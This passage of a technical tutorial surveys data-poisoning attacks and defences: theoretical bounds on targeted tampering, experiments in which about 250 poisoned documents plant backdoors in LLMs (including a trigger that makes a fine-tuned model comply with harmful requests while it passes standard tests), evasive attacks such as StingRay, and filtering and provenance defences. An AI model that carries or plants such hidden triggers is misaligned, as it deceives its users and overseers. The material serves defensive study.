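Even if such a classifier exists, training may not find it. Gupta and colleagues changed an average of about 11 labels per target in the digits data and retrained, and the new classifier gave the wanted answer only 17% of the time. On a dataset of pullovers and shirts, the attack succeeded 98% of the time but changed an average of 13% of the labels. An attack can therefore require very few changes, as in the two-label case, but most targets need more.

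The owner of a dataset can't easily find out which inputs are exposed. Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes would be enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their software instead calculates lower and upper limits on the number needed. For the digits, the lower limit averaged 0.03 labels, which guaranteed almost nothing. The owner would also have to guess which input the attacker is targeting.

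### Making a rare failure likely

Training on different samples from the same population produces different models, which may classify a borderline input differently. Let μ be the probability that a model trained on an untampered sample misclassifies a particular email. An attacker can try to raise the probability of misclassification above μ by influencing which sample the training algorithm receives, without adding any false labels.

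Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, study the standard form of malicious noise, in which the attacker can neither choose which records to replace nor see the later ones, but they allow only correctly labelled replacements that the population could produce. They call this p-tampering, where p is the probability that the attacker controls a given record. If the training algorithm involves no randomness, such an attacker can raise the probability of misclassifying the chosen email from μ to at least

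μ + p × μ(1 − μ) / (1 − p(1 − μ)) = μ / (1 − p(1 − μ)),

less an amount that the attacker can make as small as they like with more computation. With μ = 20% and p = 10%, the result is 21.7%. With p = 50%, it is 33%.

An even weaker attacker can only keep a record or replace it with a new random draw. With μ = 20% and p = 10%, this attacker still reaches 21.6%. Every record is still a genuine draw from the population, so inspecting records individually cannot reveal the tampering.

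Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if the class of models contains a perfect one, learning can still achieve low overall error under p-tampering, for any p below 100%. The guarantee fails for some problems if the attacker can choose which records to replace after seeing them.

That choice also makes attacks on a single input much stronger. The same three researchers analyse it in a later paper, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). Let q be the probability that training on m honest records has some bad outcome, such as a filter that misclassifies the fraudster's email. An attacker who sees the whole sample can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing no more than

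√(m × ln(1/(q × γ)))

records with other correctly labelled ones. If the bad outcome has a 1% chance on honest data and the attacker wants a 99% chance, the numbers are:

| Records in the dataset | Replacements needed, at most | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 303 | 3.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.3% |

Coin tosses show why so few changes are enough. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of 4,883 heads or fewer is about 1%. But a typical result has about 5,000 heads, so turning over 117 of them (1.2% of the coins) produces a result this rare.

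The proof extends this to any bad outcome. Each possible dataset has a count, which is the fewest records that would have to be replaced to produce the bad outcome. Replacing one record changes this count by at most 1. If the m records are independent, such a count rarely differs from its average by more than a few times √m (concentration of measure). The count is zero when an honest dataset already has the bad outcome, which happens with probability q. If zero occurs that often, the average can't be far above it. For 10,000 records and q = 1%, the average is at most 152.

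The result depends only weakly on the probability q because q appears inside a logarithm. Even if only one honest dataset in a billion would produce a filter that misclassifies the email, the attacker would need to replace at most 503 of the 10,000 records.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The honest records are independent draws from one population.
- The training algorithm is deterministic. If it uses randomness, the theorem still applies to a bad outcome defined by the dataset alone, such as "training on these records fails on this email more than half the time".
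- The attacker knows the training algorithm and the true labels.
- The bad outcome has some chance of happening on honest data. If it is impossible, the theorem promises the attacker nothing.

The 2018 proof shows that suitable replacements exist, but not how to find them efficiently. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives a method that finds them in polynomial time, and the number of replacements is of the same order as in the 2018 proof. The attacker can decide on each record without seeing later ones, but must check many hypothetical datasets for the bad outcome. With a large neural network, each check could require another full training run.

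Etesami and colleagues point out that these attacks are consistent with the defences that limit a model's overall error. The formula helps to explain why. With a good algorithm, the probability q of a high overall error on honest data often shrinks exponentially with the dataset's size, m. Then ln(1/q) and the number of replacements both grow in proportion to m, so the attacker must replace a fixed share of the data. The probability of misclassifying one borderline email may shrink much more slowly, or not at all.

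### What repeating the cross-validation adds

Analysts often repeat cross-validation with new shuffles and average the scores, which reduces the noise from any one split. But every repetition uses the same records, which don't include the fraudster's email. The analyst also can't estimate the probability q by reshuffling these records, because q describes what would happen with new datasets.

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues also covers attacks that leave the cross-validation score looking ordinary, because the "bad outcome" can be any property of the dataset. For example, it can be that the final filter misclassifies the chosen email *and* the cross-validation score, averaged over all possible shuffles, is in its usual range. Suppose that 1% of honest datasets of 10,000 records produce a filter that misclassifies the email, and that 95% of those datasets have a score in the usual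 range. The combined outcome then has a probability of 0.95%, and the limit on replacements rises from 303 to 304, so in theory an attacker can get both the error they want and an ordinary repeated cross-validation score by replacing one more record.

The same argument applies to any other test the analyst computes from the dataset alone, provided that honest datasets with this failure usually pass it. This holds for the strongest possible attacker, but a real attacker may not be able to find the right replacements for every combination of tests.

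### A fixed number of altered documents

The share of records in the table above falls as the dataset grows, but the number of records still rises. Experiments with language models suggest that for some backdoors, the number of altered documents needed hardly rises. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words).

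Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

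The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the tampered share was:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tampered share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the metric were accuracy, the ε bound would limit the effect of altered held-out text to less than 0.0002 percentage points for the largest model. The bound tightens as the dataset grows, but the backdoor works as well as before. The number of altered documents is therefore a better guide to the risk of a backdoor than the tampered share of the data.

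Developers rarely cross-validate large language models because each fold would require another full training run. They usually hold out one sample of text instead. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model contains about 260 million documents. A random holdout of 100,000 documents would have only about a 9% chance of including any of the 250 altered ones.

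Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it performed about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. It also behaved normally when a request contained a similar phrase, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger could still miss the backdoor.

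Such a small share should also have little effect on the average quality of a model's predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that if a model's loss varies smoothly with its parameters, a small tampered share ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean data is lowest at the untampered parameters and almost flat nearby, so it rises only in proportion to ε², which means that a share ten times smaller raises it a hundred times less.

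In Halder and colleagues' pretraining runs, however, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, the tampered share of the data, which the smooth theory can't explain. They propose that rare, extreme examples in the data cause this. In their simplified model, the exponent can be well below 2 and sometimes below 1. If it were one half, a tampered share a hundred times smaller would still do a tenth of the damage. They used larger tampered shares than backdoor studies do and did not test for backdoors, so their results don't show how much 250 documents would change the average.

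Later experiments also suggest that the number of altered examples matters, but the number needed varies between studies. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that operate software tools. Across 161 runs, success again depended on the number of altered examples rather than their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost identical training losses, while the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. In the study of add-ons, 23 examples were enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough for one with 7 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that success increased with model size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

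It is less clear how long a backdoor planted in pretraining survives. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some evidence about tampering that tries to make a model favour one of two named things without a trigger. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the preference for the attacker's choice rose by 3 points when 0.001% of the training tokens were altered, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. The dataset's size stayed the same, so a larger share also meant more altered text, and the figures can't separate the effect of the share from that of the amount. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in this model, but less than 15% remained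 in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

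## Searching the dataset for altered records

Cross-validation gives a result for every record, and the score is the average of these results. An analyst who suspects tampering can keep the individual results and look for records whose labels differ from the fold models' predictions. No fold model has trained on the records it predicts, so it can't have memorised their labels. When the two differ, either the prediction or the label is wrong. The analyst can use cross-validation as a filter by flagging all such records, then deleting or checking them.

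### How many of the flags are right

Suppose an attacker flips the labels of 50 randomly chosen emails out of 1,000, and the fold models have a clean error of 10%. The filter then sorts the emails as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Flipped label | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The filter finds 45 of the 50 flipped labels, but it flags 14% of the dataset, and only about a third of the flagged emails (32%) have a false label. The other 95 are honest emails that the models misclassified. With two classes, random flips and a clean error of c,

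share of flags that are right = ε(1 − c) / (ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)c).

The share of flags that are right is exactly one half when the tampered share of records, ε, equals the clean error, and lower when ε is smaller. With a clean error of 10%, 8% of flags are right if 1% of records are tampered with, and about one in 1,100 if 0.01% are.

Deleting all 140 flagged emails leaves 860, of which only five (0.6%) have a false label, but the analyst can no longer use cross-validation to estimate the error. The original fold models make no mistakes on the remaining emails, because the analyst has deleted every email they misclassified. New fold models would also make unusually few mistakes on these emails, although the error on new emails may still be about 10%.

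### Majority and consensus votes

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) reduces the number of wrong flags by using several training algorithms. For each fold, the method trains one model per algorithm on the other folds and compares each model's predictions with the held-out labels. A majority filter removes a record if more than half of the predictions differ from its label. A consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

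Brodley and Friedl calculate the effect of voting on the assumption that the models make their mistakes independently. With three algorithms that each have a 10% error, the chance that at least two of them misclassify the same email is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%. For the 1,000 emails above, this gives:

| Filter | Honest emails flagged | Flipped labels found (of 50) | Share of flags that are right |
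|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Majority of three | 27 | 49 | 65% |
| Consensus of three | 1 | 36 | 97% |

If all three algorithms make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing, and 32% of the flags are still right. Real algorithms fall in between because some emails are hard for all of them.

Some of the hard records are exceptions, such as a legitimate email that reads like an advertisement. A model that has learned only the general rule cannot distinguish an exception from a false label. A consensus filter keeps the exception if at least one algorithm can learn it. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus when data are scarce and a majority vote when data are plentiful. On five datasets, they found that filtering significantly improved accuracy when up to 30% of labels were wrong.

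### Repeating the split

In *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels*, Wen, Kalander and colleagues at Huawei (2021) repeat the filtering five times, with new random folds each time. Each run uses ten folds, and they train each fold model on blends of two records and their labels, which makes individual labels harder to memorise. They trust a record if the prediction matches its label in at least two of the five runs.

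They keep the remaining records and train the final model on them, giving each record a mixture of its original label and the label that the fold models predicted most often. The more the fold models disagreed, the more weight the original label gets.

Wen and colleagues derive a formula for the quality of the trusted records. For a single run with Q classes, random flips and fold models of accuracy q,

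share of trusted labels that are true = (1 − ε)q / ((1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)/(Q − 1)).

In the email example, this is 855/860, so the filter is correct for 99.4% of the emails it keeps and 32% of those it flags. More classes help, because the filter keeps a false label only if the model makes the one mistake that matches it. The formula also assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on the record's true class.

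Wen and colleagues tested the full method on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The table follows from their counts.

| Share of labels altered | Images trusted | False labels among them | Images not trusted | Share of these with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46,659 | 0 | 3,341 | 0% |
| 20% | 37,111 | 153 | 12,889 | 76% |
| 40% | 27,505 | 375 | 22,495 | 87% |
| 60% | 18,127 | 823 | 31,873 | 92% |
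| 80% | 9,070 | 2,468 | 40,930 | 92% |

Even when no labels have been altered, the method flags 3,341 images, so a long list of flags is not evidence of tampering. When 80% of the labels are altered, more than a quarter of those it does not flag are false.

### Confident learning

The filters so far use only the predicted class. Confident learning also uses the probability that the model gives to each class. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe it as one of the most prominent methods based on out-of-fold predictions, and it works as follows:

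1. For each class, take the records that carry its label, and average the probability that the fold models give to that class. This average is the threshold for the class.
2. For each record, find the classes whose predicted probability is above their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable.
3. Count how often the chosen class differs from the label, separately for each pair of classes.
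4. Scale the counts to match the number of records with each label, which gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are false.
5. Flag that many records, starting with those whose labels look least likely.

Suppose the average probability of "spam" among emails with that label is 80%, and the average for "legitimate" is 90%. An email labelled "legitimate" with a spam probability of 85% counts as probable spam because it exceeds the 80% threshold. An email with a spam probability of 60% reaches neither threshold, so it doesn't count, although a plain filter would flag it. If the models were less sure about spam and the spam threshold were 55%, the second email would count too.

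Pickler and colleagues compared confident learning with many other methods. They set each method to flag as many records as there were false labels, so the share of false labels a method missed equals the share of its flags that were wrong. An analyst would normally have to guess how many records to flag.

| Dataset and false labels | Missed by plain out-of-fold disagreement | Missed by confident learning (best of three variants) | Missed by one network without folds |
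|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% flipped at random | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% flipped from each class to one other class | 33% | 23% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% flipped from each class to one other class | 63% | 38% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong through annotators' mistakes | 30% | 37% | 23% |
| Clothing1M, 38% wrong in the original data | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Food-101N, 19% wrong in the original data | 44% | 45% | 35% |

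The last column shows the method that Pickler and colleagues found most reliable, which doesn't use cross-validation. It trains a single network on the whole dataset, averages the predicted probabilities for each record over all epochs, and compares the average for the record's label with the average for the most likely other label. This can work because networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual false labels. Pickler and colleagues conclude that out-of-fold predictions don't consistently improve detection, and that most methods other than confident learning work better with training on the whole dataset.

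Results on tabular data varied widely between datasets. With 20% of labels flipped at random, plain out-of-fold disagreement missed about 1% of the false labels in a dataset of mushrooms and 41% in one of fetal heart recordings. The single-network method missed 0.2% and 31%, respectively.

Both out-of-fold methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 when the false labels followed a pattern than when they were random. This suggests they may work poorly against an attacker, who can choose a pattern much harder to detect than the one in this benchmark.

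### Labels that an attacker chose

*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) tests a more deliberate attack. The simulated attacker uses a model trained on clean data to find the 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients, the ones that would change the model most in training. It then gives each of them a wrong label.

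The defender briefly trains three small networks of different designs on the tampered dataset and flags an image if all three give its label a probability below one half. Of the flagged images, 88% had false labels, and the flags covered 80% of all the false labels. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that means flagging about 11,400, including 1,400 with correct labels, and missing 2,500 with false ones. Deleting every flagged image would leave about 6.5% of the remaining labels false. This is a consensus filter without folds, so it depends on stopping the training before the networks memorise the false labels.

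Horváth and colleagues mainly want to choose good subsets for training, and their results show the cost of filtering too strictly. They kept a quarter of the images in each case and trained a larger network on them:

| Images kept | False labels among them | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 74.7% |
| Those that networks fit most easily | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| Those of middling difficulty | 3.6% | 85.9% |

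The subset with almost no false labels produced a worse model than the one with 3.6%, because it contained mostly easy images.

The attacker in these experiments can see the dataset and change any labels, up to half of them, but must do so before the defender trains the three networks. Horváth and colleagues also tried an attacker who mislabels images on which a model's predictions fluctuate during training, as a simple way to evade detection. Their selection methods still improved accuracy considerably. They did not test an attacker who knows the defender's networks, or one who optimises the label changes against the defender's training method. Their attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, so the results don't cover targeted attacks or backdoors either.

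They also limit their claims to datasets where false labels are mostly harder for a briefly trained network to fit than true ones. An attacker who relabels all spam from one sender would probably violate this condition, because a network can learn that rule quickly.

### Reject on Negative Impact

A harmful record may have a label that is plausible according to the model. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a defence first proposed for spam filters, therefore measures how a record affects the model. The defender trains one model with the record and one without it, and compares their errors on held-out data. If the record raises the error by more than a threshold, the defender rejects it.

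RONI works when individual records do a lot of damage. An attacker might send a spam email that contains every word in the dictionary, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. One such email can noticeably raise the error on legitimate mail.

Most attacks spread the damage over many records. Suppose 50 altered records together raise the error on clean data by 5 percentage points, an average of 0.1 points each. With 50 validation records, one mistake changes the measured error by 2 points, so the smallest change RONI can detect is 20 times the average effect of an altered record. Most altered records will cause no measured change, while some unaltered ones will happen to flip a borderline prediction and appear to raise the error by 2 points.

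Enlarging the validation set helps only if the set becomes very large. Suppose adding an altered record makes 0.3% of predictions worse and 0.2% better, a net loss of 0.1 percentage points. The defender needs about 20,000 validation records for this loss to be twice its standard error. Training on very small samples would make each record matter more, but it would also separate altered records that do harm only together.

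Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested RONI on linear regression, using data on medicine doses, loans and house prices. Their attacker adds records with values in the normal range, up to 20% of the training set. They used 50 validation records, as in the original version of RONI, and averaged the results over five trials. With ridge regression, a common regularised form of linear regression, RONI raised the average squared error by 18% compared with no defence. Their explanation is that RONI can identify only high-impact records, while the attack records resemble ordinary ones.

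Their own defence, TRIM, did much better. It first fits the regression to a random subset of the records, the same size as the unaltered part of the dataset. It then selects the records that this model predicts best, refits the model to them, and repeats until the error stops changing. In all their tests on ridge regression and the LASSO, TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the untampered baseline or below it.

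Jagielski and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the best possible subset, though TRIM may not always find it. If the attacker adds one record for every five honest ones, the average squared error in ordinary least squares on at least 80% of the honest records is at most 1.25 times the error of an untampered model. The defender has to know how many records the attacker added, and most records must be honest. The experiments used attacks designed to damage ordinary regression, not to evade TRIM.

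### Attack records with little individual impact

An attacker can also run RONI's test before releasing the records. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) introduces *StingRay*, an attack that can make a malware detector accept one particular malicious Android app. The attacker takes harmless apps that resemble it and adds a few of its features to each, such as permissions it requests. They then measure each modified app's effect on a model of their own, discard any that does too much damage, and continue until the remaining apps together cause the intended mistake. In the malware experiments, the limit was 425 modified apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

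The modified apps are still harmless, so the label "harmless" is correct. Suciu and colleagues submitted thousands of them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Of the modified apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89% were also rated harmless.

Suciu and colleagues also built a stronger version of RONI for a defender who already knows which app the detector got wrong. It draws small training sets on which the detector classifies that app correctly, adds one suspect record to each, retrains, and counts how often the app becomes misclassified. They report that *StingRay* bypassed both versions. They also note that records that cause the mistake only in combination may pass any test that examines them one at a time. Repeated retraining also takes a lot of computation, since the number of models grows with the number of records.

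### Altered records that vouch for each other

A fold model's prediction works rather like a vote among similar training records. When those records are unaltered, the prediction differs from an altered record's label and the filter flags the record, but when most of them are also altered, the prediction matches the label and the filter misses it.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 emails contain a certain phrase, that all 50 are spam, and that an attacker relabels 40 of them as legitimate. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on about 36 emails with the phrase that are labeled legitimate and 9 that are labeled spam. If the models learn to classify these emails by the phrase, they predict "legitimate" for all of them. A filter that flags emails whose labels differ from the predictions then passes the 40 false labels and flags the 10 true ones. If the analyst deletes the flagged emails,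 every remaining email with the phrase has the attacker's label.

The attacker altered only 4% of the dataset. If the 40 flips had been random, the filter would have found about 36 of them. So honest records need to be in the majority among each kind of record that the model can tell apart, not just overall.

Keeping near-copies in the same fold doesn't solve this, because the 40 emails may share only the phrase. Voting may not help either, since every algorithm trains on the same 40 false labels and can learn the same rule. Brodley and Friedl assume that label errors are independent of the model. They warn that this assumption fails for some data, and that if the same process labelled all the records, high accuracy in cross-validation may only mean that the model has learned the systematic errors.

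RONI has a similar weakness. Removing one of the 40 emails leaves 39 others that teach the model the same rule, so the measured impact is close to zero. If the validation set also contains some of them, removing them all would even appear to make the model worse. (Testing all the records from one source together avoids the first problem, if the analyst knows the sources.)

A model that is too simple to learn the attacker's pattern can be a better filter than one that learns it. In the earlier example with two regularisation strengths and 10% of records altered, the weakly regularised model learned the pattern. It would flag 10% of the altered records and 12% of the honest ones, which is slightly worse than flagging records at random. The strongly regularised model would flag 90% of the altered records and 6% of the honest ones, so about 62% of the records it flagged would be altered. But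 the weakly regularised model had the better cross-validation score on the tampered data, so an analyst who chose the filter by that score would pick the wrong one.

The filters in this section treat a correct prediction as evidence that a record is unaltered, whereas Yu and colleagues' iterative filtering for unlearnable examples treats it as evidence of tampering. An analyst therefore has to know which kind of attack to expect before interpreting a correct prediction.

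### Using flags to direct human checking

A flagged record doesn't have to be deleted. Pickler and colleagues assume in their benchmark that a specialist checks each flagged record and labels it correctly. Under that assumption, a wrong flag wastes some of the specialist's time but doesn't harm the dataset. Brodley and Friedl also mention earlier work in which a human expert decided whether each unusual record was an error or an exception.

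In the first example of this section, checking the 140 flagged emails would correct 45 of the 50 flipped labels and keep all 95 unaltered ones in the dataset. Checking 140 emails at random would find only about seven flipped labels. The filter is therefore useful for finding altered records, even though about two thirds of the emails it flags are unaltered.

Human checking is less effective against clean-label attacks. A specialist who examined one of the modified apps in *StingRay* would find a harmless app, correctly labelled. To notice the attack, they would have to ask why so many harmless apps request the same unusual permissions.

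Wrong flags can also lead a checker to altered records that the filter passed. In the example with the phrase, the filter flags ten obvious spam emails that are correctly labeled. A checker who asks why the models got these wrong may notice the phrase, search for it, and find the other 40 emails that contain it. But an attacker who can replace records as well as relabel them could have removed those ten emails, leaving nothing for the filter to flag.

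## Splitting the data by source and by time

A random split puts some of an attacker's records in every fold, so the fold models can learn the attacker's false labels. It also hides a dishonest contributor, because shuffling spreads each contributor's records evenly across the folds and all the fold scores look alike. An analyst who knows where the records came from can avoid both problems by splitting by source.

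### Leave-one-source-out validation

In leave-one-source-out validation, each fold holds all the records from one source, such as a hospital, a sensor or a user account. The analyst trains each fold's model on the other sources and looks at the error for each source separately.

Suppose five sources each supply 200 emails, and one of them has flipped 40% of its labels at random. Assume that every fold model has a clean error of 5%. On the dishonest source, the expected error is

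0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 41%.

In a random split, about 8% of the labels in each fold are false, so the expected error is

0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 95% = 12.2%.

| Fold | Random split | Split by source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 41% |
| Average | 12% | 12% |

The errors of the random folds would vary by 2 or 3 points by chance, but this variation wouldn't point to any particular source. Both splits have the same average error, so splitting by source helps only if the analyst looks at the error for each source.

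If the labels were flipped at random, the analyst could also find the dishonest source by running ordinary cross-validation and grouping the mistakes by source. Holding out the whole source matters when the false labels follow a pattern. In the earlier attack, 50 spam emails contain a certain phrase and the attacker relabels 40 of them as legitimate. Suppose those 40 come from one of the five sources, the other ten come from the remaining four, and the models have a 5% error rate on emails without the phrase.

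With random folds, the models learn to classify these emails as legitimate, so the dishonest source has an error of 4%, lower than the 6% for the other sources. Without the dishonest source, the phrase appears in the training data only in emails labelled as spam. If a model trained on that data therefore classifies all 40 emails as spam, the source's error rises to 24%.

Attacks that need only a few records are harder to detect. In the earlier backdoor example, ten spam emails with an odd phrase were labeled "legitimate", and the models classified 92% of other emails correctly. If all ten came from one source of 200 emails, a model trained on emails without the phrase would classify about nine of them as spam, contradicting their labels. The source's error would rise from 8% to about 12%. That rise is only about two standard errors, and among many honest sources a few would have an error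 that high by chance. A clean-label attack may not show up at all, because a model trained on the other sources will usually predict the correct labels.

### Filtering by provenance

Leave-one-source-out validation measures how well the other sources predict a given source. The analyst can also measure the reverse, which is whether a source's records make the model better or worse at predicting everything else. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, do this using provenance, the record of where each data point came from and who handled it. Their first version requires some trusted records:

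1. Group the untrusted records by origin, for example by device, firmware version or user account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted records.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, delete the group permanently.
5. Repeat with the next group.

This resembles RONI, but it tests whole groups instead of single records, so it can reveal damage that is spread too thinly for RONI to detect. It also takes far less computation, because the number of models grows with the number of groups, not the number of records.

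Their second version needs no trusted records. The analyst puts half of each group into a training set and half into an evaluation set, then trains models with and without each group as before. When testing a group, the analyst also removes its records from the evaluation set, so a dishonest source can't influence its own assessment.

A small simulation shows why a suspect source's records should be removed from the evaluation set as well as the training data. Baracaldo and colleagues generated 200 genuine records, each a single number whose label tends to change at zero, and added 30 false records from one source. The false records moved the model's boundary between the classes to 2.84, and removing them from the training data moved it back to −0.20. This improved the model, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation set still contained the false records. With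 those records removed from the evaluation set too, dropping them from training raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, correctly showing that the source was harmful.

The 2017 experiments tested only the version with trusted records. In one set, the attacker took genuine records from an artificial two-class dataset, flipped their labels and moved their inputs towards the other class. Each device contributed 50 records. The table shows accuracy on genuine test records; guessing would be right half the time.

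| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI with a calibrated threshold | Provenance filter | Genuine records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The provenance filter helped a great deal against large attacks, but with 10% of devices compromised it did worse than no defence. Deleting an honest group by mistake can do more harm than keeping a small number of altered records. In a related test with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the filter needed about 120 trusted records before it began to help, and it came close to the ideal result with 280.

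*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), by the same researchers, adds a calibration step to reduce wrong deletions. The analyst first measures how much accuracy changes when trusted groups enter or leave the training data. The analyst then deletes an untrusted group only if removing it improves accuracy by more than a threshold, set one standard deviation above the average change. If the changes follow a bell curve, the filter still deletes about 16% of honest groups. With 300 trusted records, the calibrated filter improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

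The 2018 experiments also tested the version without trusted records on handwritten zeros and fours. It improved the final model only when less than 25% of the data were altered. Baracaldo and colleagues explain that altered records can contaminate the evaluation set. Removing the suspected group's records still leaves those of any other dishonest groups.

In all these simulations, each device sent either only altered records or only genuine ones. If an attacker mixed the two on one device, removing that device would help less, so the device would be harder to detect.

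### How many sources must be honest

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that learning can succeed without any trusted data as long as more than half of the sources are honest. The attacker may see all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt and can replace their records with anything.

The newsletter example shows why knowing the sources helps. Suppose a newsletter is spam and makes up 10% of everyone's email. Four honest sources supply 200 emails each, including 20 copies of the newsletter labelled as spam. A fifth source also supplies 200 emails, but 80 of them are copies labelled as legitimate. The pooled dataset then has 80 copies with each label, and no analysis of the pooled data can break the tie. If the data is split by source, four sources label the newsletter as spam and only one labels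 it as legitimate.

Konstantinov and colleagues' method measures the distance between every pair of sources as the largest difference in error that any model in the chosen class shows between them. It keeps the sources that are close to at least half of the others, and trains on all of those. Because honest sources are in the majority, any source it keeps must be close to at least one honest source, so including it can't do much harm.

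As the number of records per source grows, the resulting model's error approaches the best possible. No method that pools the records and ignores their sources can guarantee this. If a share α of the sources is corrupt, every such method has some problem, solvable without error on honest data, on which its error exceeds α / (8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 5%. For one corrupt source in five, this error threshold is 3.1%, however many records there are.

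Adding sources without adding records to each doesn't solve the problem. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that any method, even one that uses the sources, has a similar lower limit of α / (8m), where m is the number of records per source. When sources are small, even honest ones differ by chance, and the method can't easily distinguish these differences from tampering.

If a small trusted sample is available, none of the other sources has to be honest. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure each source's distance from the trusted sample instead of from the other sources, and give distant sources less weight in training. They choose how strongly distance affects the weights by five-fold cross-validation on the trusted records alone.

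They tested this on animal photographs, with 500 trusted images and 59 untrusted sources of 500 images each. They used six kinds of corruption, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images, on 85 classification tasks, which gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the trusted images alone in 442 comparisons and roughly equalled it in the other 68. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as training on the trusted images alone in every comparison. None of these corruptions was designed to make a source look close to the trusted sample.

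For language models, *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) counts how many sources support each behaviour instead of how many sources are honest. It assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. The method fine-tunes a separate model on each source and uses the models together to write new training answers. In the strictest version, a word's probability returns to its value before fine-tuning unless the models all raise it or all lower it. A fresh model then trains on the new answers.

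In one experiment, data from all four sources trained the model to recognise the purpose of a user's request, and data from one, two or three of them also trained it to give bad medical advice. The fresh model gave bad advice in only 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers, even with three bad sources, so a single source without the bad advice was enough to block most of it. The fresh model also recognised about 87% of requests, up from 66% before fine-tuning.

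Requiring every source to agree also removes useful behaviour that any one source doesn't teach. Narang and colleagues tried requiring support from only three of the four models. This gave 1 bad medical answer out of 80 with one bad source, 13 with two and 36 with three. Their sources were artificial, and they did not test attackers who adapt their data to the consensus rule.

### Comparing performance before and after retraining

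Many organisations retrain their models as new data arrive. The analyst can then treat each period as a source and test the existing model on the latest records before adding them to the training data. If a filter has a clean error of 5% and 40% of the labels in a month's email are false, its measured error for that month rises to 41%, as it did for the dishonest source.

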